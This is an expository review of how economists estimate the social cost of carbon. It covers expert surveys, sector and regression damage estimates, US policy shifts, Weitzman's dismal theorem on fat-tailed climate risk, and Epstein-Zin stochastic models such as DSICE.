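The Interagency Working Group replaced these improvised figures in 2010. For each of three discount rates, it averaged 150,000 runs, using three models, five scenarios and 10,000 draws of climate sensitivity for each combination. By its 2016 update, the SCC for 2020 was $12 at a discount rate of 5%, $42 at 3% and $62 at 2.5%. Metcalf and Stock value the procedure more than the numbers, because outsiders can check it and the government can update it as research improves. The history supports their case for a common procedure, but it is weaker evidence for IAMs as such, since some of the agencies' inconsistent figures also came from surveys of published SCC estimates.

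### Could experts do better?

Pindyck would ask experts about catastrophe directly. They would say how likely climate change is to cut output by various large amounts, and how far emissions would have to fall to remove the danger. If B is the present value of avoiding the catastrophe and ΔE is the number of tonnes that the world must not emit, then

SCC = B / ΔE

As an example, he imagines a 20% chance that output is 10% lower in fifty years, a 10% chance that it is 30% lower and a 5% chance that it is 50% lower. The expected loss is 7.5% of output. To complete the calculation with invented figures, suppose that world output is $130 trillion and grows by 2% a year, that the loss starts in year 50 and is permanent, and that preventing it requires 2 trillion tonnes of abatement. The SCC is then about $96 a tonne at a discount rate of 4%, $308 at 3% and $40 at 5%.

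Pindyck concedes that his result would still depend on the discount rate. Because all the harm in this example is at least fifty years away, the result depends on the rate even more than it does in DICE, where lowering the rate from 5% to 3% raises the SCC from $32 to $87. His method is much easier to follow than an IAM, but his first objection to IAMs applies to it too.

Metcalf and Stock doubt that a panel of experts would produce a figure anyone could replicate. They also expect governments to choose the panel's members for political balance, and say that a ban on using IAMs would exclude many of the people who know most. But Pindyck was content for experts to consult IAMs if they wished.

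He later carried out a survey of this kind. *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2016) argues that the average harm per tonne over a large cut in emissions is a better guide to policy than the harm from one more tonne, which is what IAMs calculate. The answers implied an SCC above $200. When he dropped the outliers and kept the experts who were most confident, it fell to $80–100, still well above the government's figure at the time. In an earlier survey, which Nordhaus published in 1994, natural scientists expected far greater losses than economists did. The average in such surveys therefore depends heavily on whom the researcher invites.

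### Measuring the damage

Economists now have much more data on damages than they had when Pindyck wrote, some of it from studies of single sectors. American maize yields hardly respond to heat until temperatures reach 25–30 °C, and then fall by about 2% for each extra day above 35 °C. Each extra day above 32 °C raises death rates in the United States by about 0.1%, and the effect in developing countries is six times as large. Economists put a money value on the deaths and add up the damages across sectors.

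Kevin Rennert and colleagues built their GIVE model in this way for *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*. Of the model's $185 a tonne, deaths from heat and cold account for $90, agriculture for $84, rising seas for only $2 and energy use for the rest. The sea-level figure is low partly because the model lets coastal regions plan ahead and adapt at the lowest cost. The agricultural figure could be anywhere from −$23, a net benefit, to $263. Adding up sectors also leaves out whatever nobody has studied, so GIVE has no value for lost species or political unrest.

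These results count against one of Pindyck's claims. He argued that unless the discount rate is very low, the most likely climate outcomes do too little harm in present value to matter, so the SCC depends almost entirely on the possibility of catastrophe. GIVE produces an SCC of $80 at a 3% discount rate without a separate catastrophe term, although its draws include some very warm futures.

The main alternative to sector studies is a regression of national output on weather. Economists compare a country's output in an unusually hot year with its output in other years, after removing whatever affected all countries at once. Since nobody chooses the weather, the comparison gives a fairly credible estimate of how a hot year affects output. According to Bilal and Stock, a temporary rise of 1 °C typically lowers output by 1–3% within a year or two. The estimate reflects quick adaptation, such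 as switching on an air conditioner, but not slower adaptation, such as installing one.

Regressions cover the whole economy, but their results can be fragile. Many suggest that warming harms hot countries and helps cold ones, with the best temperature close to that of the United States. Richard Newell and colleagues tested 800 versions of these regressions on data not used to estimate them and found little support for this pattern. Results for storms differ even in sign. Several studies find that disasters reduce output or employment, while one study of American counties finds that they tend to raise economic activity, possibly because GDP counts rebuilding as output.

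The best-known dispute ended in a retraction. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. Using data from more than 1,600 regions, they projected that world income would be 19% lower within 26 years than it would have been without further climate change, whatever happened to emissions. A group of central banks built the results into its climate scenarios. Critics then found that removing a single country with faulty data, Uzbekistan, cut the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Another critic objected that the analysis treated neighbouring regions as if they provided independent evidence, which made the results look too certain. Kotz and colleagues corrected the data and changed the method, which lowered their mid-century figure only from 19% to 17%. But the changes were too extensive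 for a published correction, and they retracted the paper in December 2025.

### Lower output or slower growth

DICE assumes that warming lowers the level of output, not its growth rate, and data on a single hot year are a poor test of that assumption. If heat cuts a country's output by 2% and the next year is normal, output returns to its old path under a level effect but stays 2% below it for good under a growth effect. The difference is small after one hot year, but under lasting warming a growth effect cuts output by another 2% every year.

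In 2015, Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz put both versions into an IAM, using one set of regression results. The SCC was $33 with a level effect and $220 with a growth effect. Pindyck had favoured growth effects, partly because money spent on coping with heat is no longer available for research and investment.

The evidence has since moved towards a position in between. In tests by Newell and colleagues, models with level effects forecast better than those with growth effects. Ishan Nath and colleagues tracked the effect of a temperature shock for ten years and found that it lasted. They also pointed out that permanent growth effects would have steadily widened the income gap between hot and cold countries, but the spread of incomes between countries has long been stable. New technology also reaches hot countries, which keeps them from falling behind indefinitely. Bilal and Stock conclude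 that each degree of lasting warming permanently lowers the path of output by 2–3%, but does not permanently reduce growth.

They admit that this conclusion depends partly on theory and judgement. A few decades of data cannot show what a temperature rise does after a century, even if the data cover more countries. Pindyck's objection therefore still applies, but more narrowly. Economists have good evidence about the first years after a small change in temperature, but they have to extrapolate to larger changes and longer periods.

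### From $50 to more than $1,000

Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig think the usual regressions use the wrong temperature. Economists remove whatever affects all countries in the same year so that they don't mistake a world recession for an effect of heat. But this also removes any harm that a warmer planet does everywhere at once, for example when hotter oceans bring more extreme weather. Bilal and Känzig instead measure how world output responds to changes in global average temperature. They find that 1 °C of warming eventually reduces output by 22%, compared with 3% when they use local temperatures. This makes both the damage and the SCC about seven times as large.

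| Estimate | Source of the damages | SCC per tonne of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus | One curve fitted to published studies, with additions for tipping points and omissions | $50 on the optimal path, $66 under current policy |
| GIVE, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* | Separate estimates for deaths, farming, energy use and sea level | $185 |
| Bilal and Känzig, local temperature | Response of output to national temperatures | About $150 |
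| Bilal and Känzig, global temperature | Response of world output to global temperature | More than $1,000 |

The gap between DICE-2023 and GIVE comes almost entirely from discounting, rather than from different estimates of climate damage. At a constant discount rate of 2%, DICE-2023 gives an SCC of $176, close to GIVE's $185. At 3%, the figures are $87 and $80. Rennert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by changing DICE-2016 into GIVE one step at a time. The SCC starts at $44. New climate and economic projections add $15, the new damage estimates add $21, and lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% adds $105.

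No plausible discount rate would reconcile Bilal and Känzig's global estimate with the others in the same way. If it is right, the warming that has already happened will eventually reduce world output by more than a fifth. The estimate relies on a single series of yearly global figures, so a few hot years that happened to coincide with recessions could affect it a great deal. Nath and colleagues use data from many countries but cannot detect harm that reaches all of them together. Bilal and Stock treat the higher estimate as credible and attribute most of the difference to ocean temperatures and extreme weather, but Bilal is an author of both papers. For now, the higher estimate is better evidence that the usual regressions miss something than that any particular figure is right.

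Modelling the world as a single economy also hides part of the harm. A dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, and poor countries tend to be hotter. Bilal and Stock report that giving extra weight to losses among the poor roughly doubles the SCC. Calculating damages for small areas rather than whole countries can also nearly double the estimated cost of climate change, because some of the worst effects fall on densely populated places. Both findings support Farmer and colleagues' complaint about representative agents, although both come from equilibrium models.

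### The number in American policy

By 2022, federal agencies had used the SCC in analyzing more than 60 major regulations. It may have had less influence than the arguments about it suggest. Metcalf and Stock wrote in 2017 that, as far as they knew, it had never determined the outcome of a major rule.

Presidents have nevertheless fought over it. Donald Trump disbanded the working group in March 2017 and withdrew its reports, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* recounts. His agencies used values of $1 to $7, which counted only harm within the United States. Joe Biden brought the group back in 2021 with an interim figure of $51, and in 2023 the EPA adopted an estimate of $190 at a discount rate of 2%. Trump disbanded the group again in January 2025. That May, the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions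 unless a law plainly requires it.

For most regulations, this has the same effect as an SCC of zero. The administration cites uncertainty as its reason. Pindyck also emphasized uncertainty but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that not knowing the size of the harm is no reason to wait, and he was willing to start with a tax at the government's figure of $21 or $33 and adjust it later. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon*, an early reply to his critique, had already complained that opponents of climate policy were misreading his argument.

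### Starting from a target

Some economists would set a target first and work out the carbon price afterwards. A government chooses a limit on warming or a date for reaching net-zero emissions, and modellers then calculate the price that would achieve it at the lowest cost. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor favour this approach, and the British government has valued carbon this way since 2009. Regulators still get a carbon price for their appraisals, but it depends on the cost of clean technology over the next few decades, and nobody has to estimate the harm a tonne of carbon will do in 2200.

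An older argument supports targets in some circumstances. Weitzman showed in 1974 that when a government is unsure what abatement will cost, the choice between taxing emissions and limiting their quantity depends on whether the harm from extra pollution rises faster than the cost of avoiding it. A tax is better if harm rises gently, but if harm rises steeply beyond some threshold, a tax that turns out too low could be disastrous and a limit is safer. A temperature limit therefore makes most sense to someone who expects damages to rise steeply, as they do in Weitzman's damage curve.

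This is also the weak point of the approach, because the target needs its own justification. A government that prefers 2 °C to 2.5 °C must believe that the harm avoided is worth the extra cost, which is the comparison a damage function is meant to make. Supporters can answer that this judgement need not come from a formula. Governments negotiated the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement, and voters can decide that some risks are not worth taking even if nobody can price them. Results from DICE-2023 give some support to this answer. In that model, holding warming below 2 °C is worth only $13 trillion less than the best path, a modest premium for insurance against the damage curve being too low.

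The choice of target still has a large effect on the price. In 2020, Noah Kaufman and colleagues calculated the carbon price the United States would need in 2025 to be on course for net-zero emissions. It was $32 a tonne for a target date of 2060, $52 for 2050 and $93 for 2040. A government can use their method to estimate the carbon price each date requires, but to choose among the dates it needs some estimate of climate damage, or at least a view of which risks are intolerable.

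## Can averages cope with catastrophe?

Cost-benefit models treat a catastrophe like any other risk, multiplying the loss by its probability and adding the result to an average. This works as long as probabilities shrink faster than losses grow. Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change may not meet this condition, which would make the average harm infinite. His argument depends on how warm the planet might get and on how bad very low consumption would be.

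### The upper tail of climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is λ / (1 − f), and its long upper tail comes from uncertainty about f, the strength of the feedbacks. Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, assumed that f follows a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve, because it is the sum of many separate processes. Dividing by 1 − f makes the distribution of sensitivity lopsided. Suppose again that λ, the warming without feedbacks, is 1.2 °C, and that f has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.13. Sensitivity is 3 °C when f is at its mean, 1.8 °C when f is two standard deviations below it, and 8.6 °C when f is two standard deviations above it. The chance of more than 6 °C is 6%, and the chance of more than 10 °C is 1.6%.

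Far up the tail, doubling the temperature only halves the chance that sensitivity exceeds it. For sensitivity to exceed 100 °C, f has to lie within 0.012 of 1, and for 200 °C within 0.006. The bell curve for f is almost flat over such a short interval, so halving the interval halves the probability. An economist who averages over this distribution has to decide how to treat values like 100 °C, which nobody considers realistic.

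Roe and Baker concluded that learning more about feedbacks would do little to reduce the chance of very large warming. According to Roe and Armour (2011), both observations and simulations give a lopsided distribution, although other researchers had questioned how lopsided it is. The IPCC's 2007 assessment gave a likely range of 2–4.5 °C and did not exclude much higher values. The 2021 assessment narrowed the range to 2.5–4 °C. In the simple model, this means a 66% chance that f lies between 0.52 and 0.70, which reduces the standard deviation of f to about 0.09 and the chance of more than 6 °C to about 2%. The tail has the same shape but contains much less probability, so on this calculation Roe and Baker were too pessimistic about the value of learning.

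### The dismal theorem

Standard welfare functions assume *constant relative risk aversion*. This means that each time consumption halves, the value of an extra dollar, or marginal utility, is multiplied by 2^φ, however poor people already are. Here φ is the parameter from DICE's welfare function. With φ = 2, marginal utility quadruples at each halving. The table compares two invented sets of probabilities for future consumption relative to today's.

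| Future consumption | Marginal utility | Slowly falling probability | Product | Quickly falling probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 7/8 | 3.5 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 | 7/64 | 1.75 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 | 7/512 | 0.875 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 1/16 | 16 | 7/4,096 | 0.44 |
| All further halvings | … | … | grows without limit | … | 0.44 |
| Expected marginal utility | | | infinite | | 7 |

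If the probability only halves at each step, each disaster adds more to the sum than the one before. If the probability falls eightfold, the sum converges to 7, and most of that comes from the first three rows.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance alone can make the sum infinite. His model compares the present with a time about two centuries ahead. The logarithm of future consumption, y, follows a bell curve. If economists knew how wide the curve was, expected marginal utility would be finite. But they have to estimate the width from n observations, which stand loosely for scientific studies, and from a prior distribution that gives some weight to every possible width. Averaging over all these bell curves produces a Student-t distribution. It looks almost the same in the middle, but for very low consumption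 the probability density falls only as a power:

density of y ∝ |y|^−(n+k)

The constant k measures the strength of prior knowledge. Marginal utility grows exponentially as y falls, and exponential growth eventually outpaces any power. If n + k = 10, the density falls by a factor of about 1,000 between the tenth halving of consumption and the twentieth, while marginal utility rises by a factor of about a million. Another hundred studies would postpone the point at which marginal utility starts to rise faster than the density falls, but no finite number of studies would remove it.

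Weitzman called this the *dismal theorem*. Taken literally, it means that people today should give up almost anything to provide one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future, whatever the rate of pure time preference.

To show that the problem was more than mathematical, he averaged the upper 5% levels of 22 studies of climate sensitivity and got about 7 °C. He then added warming from the carbon dioxide and methane that heated soils might release. This gave him a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually bring more than 10 °C of warming, and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He described these as "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and they now look high. When fitted to the IPCC's 2021 range, the simple feedback model gives about a 0.2% chance of more than 10 °C, although it omits the soil emissions.

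### Nordhaus on the conditions

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but thought it applied only under very special conditions. He compared the problem to writing a building code for earthquakes. Planners might start by ignoring any earthquake less likely than 1% a year and requiring houses to stand 100 metres from the fault. They then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. Usually the required distance soon stops changing much. Under the dismal theorem it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres and beyond, so no best distance exists.

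A fat tail does not guarantee this outcome, because the result depends on how fast the probabilities fall compared with how fast marginal utility rises, as the table shows. Nordhaus points out that Weitzman put the fat tail in the logarithm of consumption, a much stronger assumption than a fat tail in consumption itself.

Nordhaus looked for evidence in economic history, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He modelled the chance of output falling below a fraction c of its earlier level as proportional to c^a, and estimated a at about 4.2 for all declines of more than roughly 15% over ten years. He concluded that even if a were 3, the sum would diverge only if risk aversion were at least 4, a higher value than economists normally observe.

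That threshold seems to be one too high. In the slowly falling column of the table, a is 1, so Nordhaus's rule would allow any risk aversion below 2. But the sum already diverges at a risk aversion of 1, because each product is then exactly 1. The correct threshold is a itself. For the worst disasters, with output down by more than 70%, Nordhaus estimates a at only 2.4, with a standard error of about 0.75, so Weitzman's risk aversion of 2 is only just below the threshold. The most extreme observations also come from a single country, Liberia, and national disasters may be a poor guide to a global one, in which no unaffected country could send aid.

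Nordhaus also objected to averaging the upper limits of 22 studies, because studies with independent evidence should together give a narrower range than each gives alone. The objection is sound, but climate studies share models and data, as Heal and Millner stress, so the right range is probably narrower than averaging gives but wider than it would be if the studies were independent.

Finally, Nordhaus suggested cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity at about 12 °C, which would rule out an infinite result. He based this on ice cores covering 400,000 years, which show temperature rising by about 11 °C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. That figure must overstate the effect of the gas, because warming also releases carbon dioxide.

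### Does a limit on warming limit the loss?

Physics supplies another limit. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, notes that the more sensitive the climate is, the longer the oceans take to warm fully. He illustrates this with a formula for warming t years after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, where S is climate sensitivity and K a constant:

T = S × [1 − exp(−K√t / S)]

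With an invented K of 0.3, warming after a century is 1.9 °C if S is 3 °C and 2.6 °C if S is 10 °C. Warming cannot exceed K√t, which is 3 °C after a century, however large S is.

Millner does not think this is enough to dismiss the theorem, because the ceiling rises with time and consumption might reach zero at some finite temperature. Under DICE-2023's damage formula, warming of 17 °C destroys all output, though that is far outside the formula's intended range. Simon Dietz found that consumption can fall to zero in PAGE even with a climate sensitivity of 3 °C. With constant relative risk aversion of 1 or more, any chance of zero consumption makes expected welfare infinitely negative.

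Several economists, including Nordhaus, also objected that the theorem leaves out policy. An infinite value for the first dollar sent to the future only means that people should send more. Once they have sent enough for everyone in the future to have something to live on, a further dollar has finite value. Millner replies that nobody can send consumption two centuries ahead with certainty, because a climate catastrophe could destroy it before then.

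He works out when abatement itself leaves the average finite. Suppose that the probability density of eventual warming falls as T^−g and that consumption falls as T^−γ. The average is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(φ − 1)

Roe and Baker's distribution has g = 2, and the older versions of DICE have γ = 2, so φ must be below 1.5. The Barrage and Nordhaus working paper uses exactly 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage curve, φ must be below about 1.15. These are ordinary values, so the conditions are less unusual than Nordhaus suggests. However, the calculation is about warming after an unlimited time, when discounting has reduced the present value of any finite loss almost to nothing.

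### The price of a bound

Nordhaus's most persuasive objection is that the welfare function implies choices no society makes. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, a planner with constant relative risk aversion above 1 would pay it even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, agrees that such a function, combined with fat tails, implies giving up close to 100% of GDP. He considers unlimited marginal utility unreasonable, and any upper limit on it makes the expected value finite.

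With a limit in place, Pindyck adds, a thin tail can justify more abatement than a fat one. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) fits a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution to the same central estimates of climate sensitivity. With greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million, the chance of at least 5 °C of warming is 25% with the fat tail and 29% with the thin one. The chance of at least 10 °C is 3.2% and 0.1% respectively. If all warming above 5 °C is equally bad, the expected harm from it is greater with the thin tail. It is greater with the fat tail only if warming above 10 °C is at least 2.3 times as bad as warming of 5–10 °C.

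The difficulty is choosing the limit. Weitzman's 2009 paper sets one by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which society dies. He derives it from the value people place on small risks of death. For an individual, that value is roughly 100 years of consumption per life, and for civilisation he suggests it might be 1,000 or more. With φ = 2, he calculates that people would give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of the end of civilisation. His formula gives very different answers for other values:

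| Assumed value of survival, in years of consumption | Minimum consumption, as a share of today's | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

All three answers are finite, and we cannot use evidence about the climate to choose between them. Other modellers set a limit less openly. Cai explains that a stochastic version of DICE replaces normally distributed growth shocks with a finite set of values to keep its expectations finite. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2012) fitted distributions with thinner tails to published estimates and found that people should generally give up less than 2% of consumption to limit warming.

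Millner would change the welfare function so that marginal utility levels off near zero consumption, with a parameter, ν, controlling how soon. In his fat-tailed example, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 cuts expected marginal utility by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further has little effect. He adds that when losses have a limit, sufficiently unlikely events cannot change which of two policies is better. The theorem he cites doesn't give the probability below which this holds. The losses Weitzman considers also have a limit, yet a risk of one in 200 still dominates the decision.

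The choice of how to measure society's welfare is partly ethical. Millner shows that society's expected loss can be infinite even when every individual's is finite, if a few people are extremely averse to risk and their preferences count as much as everyone else's. He also criticises Weitzman for averaging wellbeing over whoever is alive, so that a few starving survivors count as heavily as billions would. Millner prefers to add up how far each person's wellbeing lies above a fixed level. This gives less weight to misery among very few survivors, but someone has to choose the level.

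### Weitzman's answer

Weitzman replied in 2011 that infinity was "a side show". His real concern was that the result depends on details nobody can check. An economist can cut off the tail, cap the loss or change the welfare function, and each choice replaces infinity with a large number whose size depends on the particular cutoff, cap or function chosen.

Weitzman gives a deliberately rough example, which he says has many serious flaws. American studies put the value of a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. At 800 parts per million, his fat-tailed distribution gives about a one-in-20 chance of at least 10 °C of warming. If that killed everyone, each person should be willing to pay about ten years' income to remove the risk. Allowing for the several centuries before the catastrophe would lower the figure, and including the loss of all future generations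 would raise it.

He also thinks uncertainty about the tail should not leave policymakers neutral. Suppose one adviser says a house needs no fire insurance and an equally credible one says it needs full cover. The owner shouldn't toss a coin, because going without insurance could be far more costly than buying it unnecessarily. Governments also can't wait to see how bad things get, because carbon dioxide levels would fall slowly even if emissions stopped completely. From a peak of 800 parts per million, they would fall to about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years.

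This supports cutting emissions faster than the standard models recommend, but Weitzman concedes that it doesn't establish how much faster. The insurance argument also applies to pandemics, engineered organisms and several other dangers he lists, and a society cannot give up 83% of its consumption for each. He answers that climate catastrophe seems more likely than most of them, so the argument again depends on estimating small probabilities.

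His critics are right that the infinite result comes from the welfare function and the chosen distributions. But their objections do not remove the dependence on the bound, which is the more serious problem for anyone who needs a number.

### What simulation can and cannot avoid

Farmer and colleagues describe fat tails by their *tail exponent*. If the chance of a loss greater than x falls as x^−a, the tail exponent is a. Thin tails have an infinite exponent. Losses have an average only if a is greater than 1, and a variance only if a is greater than 2. Farmer and colleagues say that many weather records have exponents close to 1, so it is meaningless to speak of an average flood. Roe and Baker's formula has an exponent of exactly 1, so taken literally it implies that climate sensitivity has no average either.

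The suggestion that agent-based models can avoid the problem by mapping the range of outcomes instead of averaging is half right. Suppose that the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x, for x of 1 or more. Half of all losses then exceed 2, and 1% exceed 100. A modeller with 10,000 runs would recover both figures quite accurately. But the average keeps rising as runs are added, typically reaching about 9 after 1,000 runs and about 16 after a million. Any simulation still gives a finite average, but the number of runs now acts as the bound.

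If a modeller reports the spread of losses instead of the average, a government choosing between two policies still needs a way to compare their spreads. Comparing their averages brings the problem back. The government could use a decision rule that doesn't rely on averages, but running the simulation won't show which rule to use. Simulations can also easily miss rare disasters. A modeller who runs a simulation 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing a disaster that has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each run, even if that disaster accounts for most of the expected harm.

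## What changes when risk is put inside an optimising model?

The planner in DICE has perfect foresight, whereas the planner in a stochastic optimising model knows only the probabilities of different outcomes and has to choose a rule that covers every situation that might arise. This planner may pay for protection that later proves unnecessary, and may save more in case the economy does badly. Risk can raise the carbon price, lower it or leave it unchanged, even when the planner takes such precautions. The simplest way to see why is to start with a model in which risk makes no difference.

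### A tax formula without risk

Golosov, Hassler and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Taxes on Fossil Fuel in General Equilibrium*, model a world economy that runs on oil, coal and clean energy and whose future productivity may be random. Their optimal carbon tax follows a short formula:

tax / world output = expected sum over j of β^j × h × m_j

Here β is the weight the planner gives to next year compared with this one, h is the fraction of output that one extra tonne in the air destroys, and m_j is the share of the tonne still in the air after j years.

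The formula rests on four assumptions. Welfare is the logarithm of consumption, which is DICE's welfare function with φ = 1. Each extra tonne in the air destroys the same fraction of the remaining output. Carbon leaves the air at a pace that does not depend on how much is already there. People save a constant share of output.

Suppose output in fifty years is Y and an extra tonne of emissions destroys a fraction h of it, or hY. Because people consume a constant share of Y and welfare is logarithmic, the value of a dollar to them is proportional to 1/Y. The welfare loss is the product of the two, so Y cancels out. If the world is twice as rich, it loses twice as much output, but each lost dollar matters half as much. The tax therefore does not depend on future growth, technology or population, or on uncertainty about them.

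In this model, uncertainty about h affects the tax only through the average value of h. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, Golosov and colleagues calculate a tax of $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide if damages turn out to be moderate and $133 if they turn out to be catastrophic. (All the tax figures here are converted from prices per tonne of carbon.) Before anyone knows which it will be, the best tax is about $16, which is the average of the two with a weight of about 7% on catastrophe. The small chance of catastrophe therefore accounts for more than half of the tax. Spreading the possible values of h further apart, even with fat tails, would not change the tax if the average stayed the same.

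The cancellation holds only if φ is exactly 1. An invented example compares a certain future consumption of 75 with an even chance of 50 or 100. A tonne of emissions does harm in proportion to consumption, averaging $10. The table gives the value of that harm, measured in dollars to someone who consumes 100.

| φ | Consumption is certain | Consumption is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $11.5 | $11.4 |
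| 1 | $13.3 | $13.3 |
| 2 | $17.8 | $20.0 |

The harm is largest when people are rich and losing a dollar matters least to them, which lowers the value placed on the harm. But the chance of being poor makes a dollar more valuable on average, which raises that value. The two effects cancel out when φ = 1.

### Separating risk from time

In DICE, φ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. Once a modeller adds risk, φ also determines how much people would pay to avoid a gamble. Market evidence suggests that the two attitudes differ. Investors demand much higher returns on shares than on safe assets, and economists often need a risk aversion of around 10 to explain this. If φ were 10, the Ramsey rule with 2% growth and a pure rate of time preference of 1% would give a discount rate of 21%, and damage in the next century would count for almost nothing.

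In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed a welfare function with a separate parameter for each attitude. It works backwards through time in two steps. The planner first replaces next year's uncertain welfare U with its *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that would be just as good:

M = [expected value of U^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

The planner then combines M with this year's consumption c:

welfare now = [(1 − β) × c^(1−1/ψ) + β × M^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

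Risk aversion, γ, appears only in the first step. If next year's welfare is equally likely to be 50 or 150, its certainty equivalent is 80 when γ is 1.5 and 54 when γ is 10. The second parameter, ψ, is the *intertemporal elasticity of substitution*, which measures how willing people are to consume less in one year and more in another. Setting γ = 1/ψ gives the usual welfare function, in which φ equals both γ and 1/ψ.

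These *Epstein-Zin preferences* let a planner be very averse to risk without discounting the future heavily. They also let the modeller choose a more patient planner, which has a large effect of its own. Many finance studies put ψ at about 1.5. With 2% growth and the same time preference of 1%, the discount rate without risk is then 1 + 2/1.5 = 2.3%, compared with 4% for φ = 1.5. Not everyone accepts so high a ψ. Cai reports that experts surveyed by Moritz Drupp and colleagues gave a median of 1 and a mean of 1.35 for the quantity corresponding to 1/ψ, both above the 0.67 implied by a ψ of 1.5.

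### DSICE

*The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017) combines these preferences with the 2007 version of DICE. The resulting model, DSICE, runs in one-year steps and adds two kinds of shock.

The first affects productivity. Part of each year's shock changes only the level of productivity, but part changes its growth rate, and this effect fades slowly. A typical growth shock adds 0.8 percentage points to growth at first, 0.62 a year later and 0.48 the year after that, eventually leaving productivity about 3.6% higher permanently. The effect of a negative shock fades just as slowly, so the economy can go through long spells of weak growth. Cai and colleagues choose the size of the shocks to match American consumption data.

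The second shock is a tipping point, such as the irreversible melting of an ice sheet. Nobody in the model knows when it will come, but warming makes it more likely. If T is the temperature and T* the threshold below which tipping cannot start, the chance of tipping in any year is

p = 1 − exp(−λ × (T − T*))

With λ at 0.3% a year per degree, staying one degree above the threshold for a century gives a chance of 1 − exp(−0.003 × 100), or 26%. At two degrees, the chance is 45%. A planner who keeps warming to 0.9 degrees above the threshold instead of one reduces the chance from 26% to 24%. In the model, this reduction is a benefit of abatement in addition to the ordinary damage it avoids. Cai and colleagues use a λ of 0.35%, which raises the 26% to 30%.

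After tipping, the damage builds up in stages over about fifty years to a permanent loss of 2.3%, 5% or 7.7% of output, each equally likely. These losses are moderate compared with Weitzman's examples, and the growth shocks are also bounded, so the results do not depend on an extreme tail.

The table shows the social cost of carbon per tonne of carbon dioxide, converted from Cai and colleagues' figures. Risk aversion is 10 in the last three rows and has no effect in the first two, where nothing is uncertain.

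| Version of the model | 2005 | Average in 2100 | Level with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk, ψ = 0.5, as in DICE-2007 | $10 | $49 | – |
| No risk, ψ = 1.5 | $26 | $106 | – |
| Growth shocks, ψ = 1.5 | $17 | $97 | $182 |
| Tipping point, ψ = 1.5 | $51 | $169 | $181 |
| Both, ψ = 1.5 | $34 | $126 | $230 |

Growth shocks lower the 2005 price from $26 to $17, but with ψ at 0.5 they raise it from $10 to $16. Risk aversion makes an uncertain future look poorer to the planner, and ψ determines the response. A planner with a low ψ strongly wants to avoid a drop in consumption and so saves more for the future, partly through abatement. A planner with a high ψ cares less about smoothing consumption and sees less reason to protect a future with less output to lose. The effect of the shocks changes sign at a ψ between 0.7 and 0.9, close to the value of 1 at which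 risk drops out of Golosov and colleagues' formula. When risk aversion is 10, the price stays between $16 and $17 for every ψ from 0.5 to 2, so the disputed value of ψ has little effect on the price in this version.

The tipping point doubles the carbon price, from $26 to $51, although the chance of tipping by 2150 is only 25%. Abatement works as insurance because it lowers the chance of tipping, which would leave the world poorer. In runs without climate policy, the planner discounts the harm from an extra tonne at 2.4% a year with the tipping point and 3.7% without it. At those rates, $100 of harm a century from now is worth about $9 today with the tipping point and $3 without it.

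Risk aversion adds little unless the possible loss is large. In one set of runs where tipping costs 2.5% of output on average, raising risk aversion (γ) from 2 to 10 raises the price only from $35 to $36. When the average loss is 10%, the same increase raises it from $75 to $95. Most of the effect of tipping comes from the expected loss and the planner's patience, and a smaller part comes from risk aversion.

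While the threat remains, part of the carbon price reflects the value of preventing or delaying the tipping event. Once the event happens, abatement cannot undo it, so that part of the price disappears at once, although nearly all the damage is still to come. A government following the model would cut its carbon tax just after the ice sheet began to collapse, which would be hard to explain to voters but is consistent with the tax's purpose.

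Growth shocks also make the future carbon price random and widely variable. A run of good years raises output, which raises both emissions and the damage from each tonne. With growth shocks alone, the price in 2100 lies between $18 and $350 in 98% of the 10,000 simulated futures. With both kinds of risk, the range is $27 to $464. In Golosov and colleagues' formula the tax is a constant share of output, but in DSICE with both risks that share can vary by a factor of two in 2100. In the later journal version, *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, Cai and Lontzek (2019) also conclude that the social cost of carbon is a random process with large variation. A government could therefore announce a rule for adjusting its carbon tax, but it could not know in advance the right tax for 2060.

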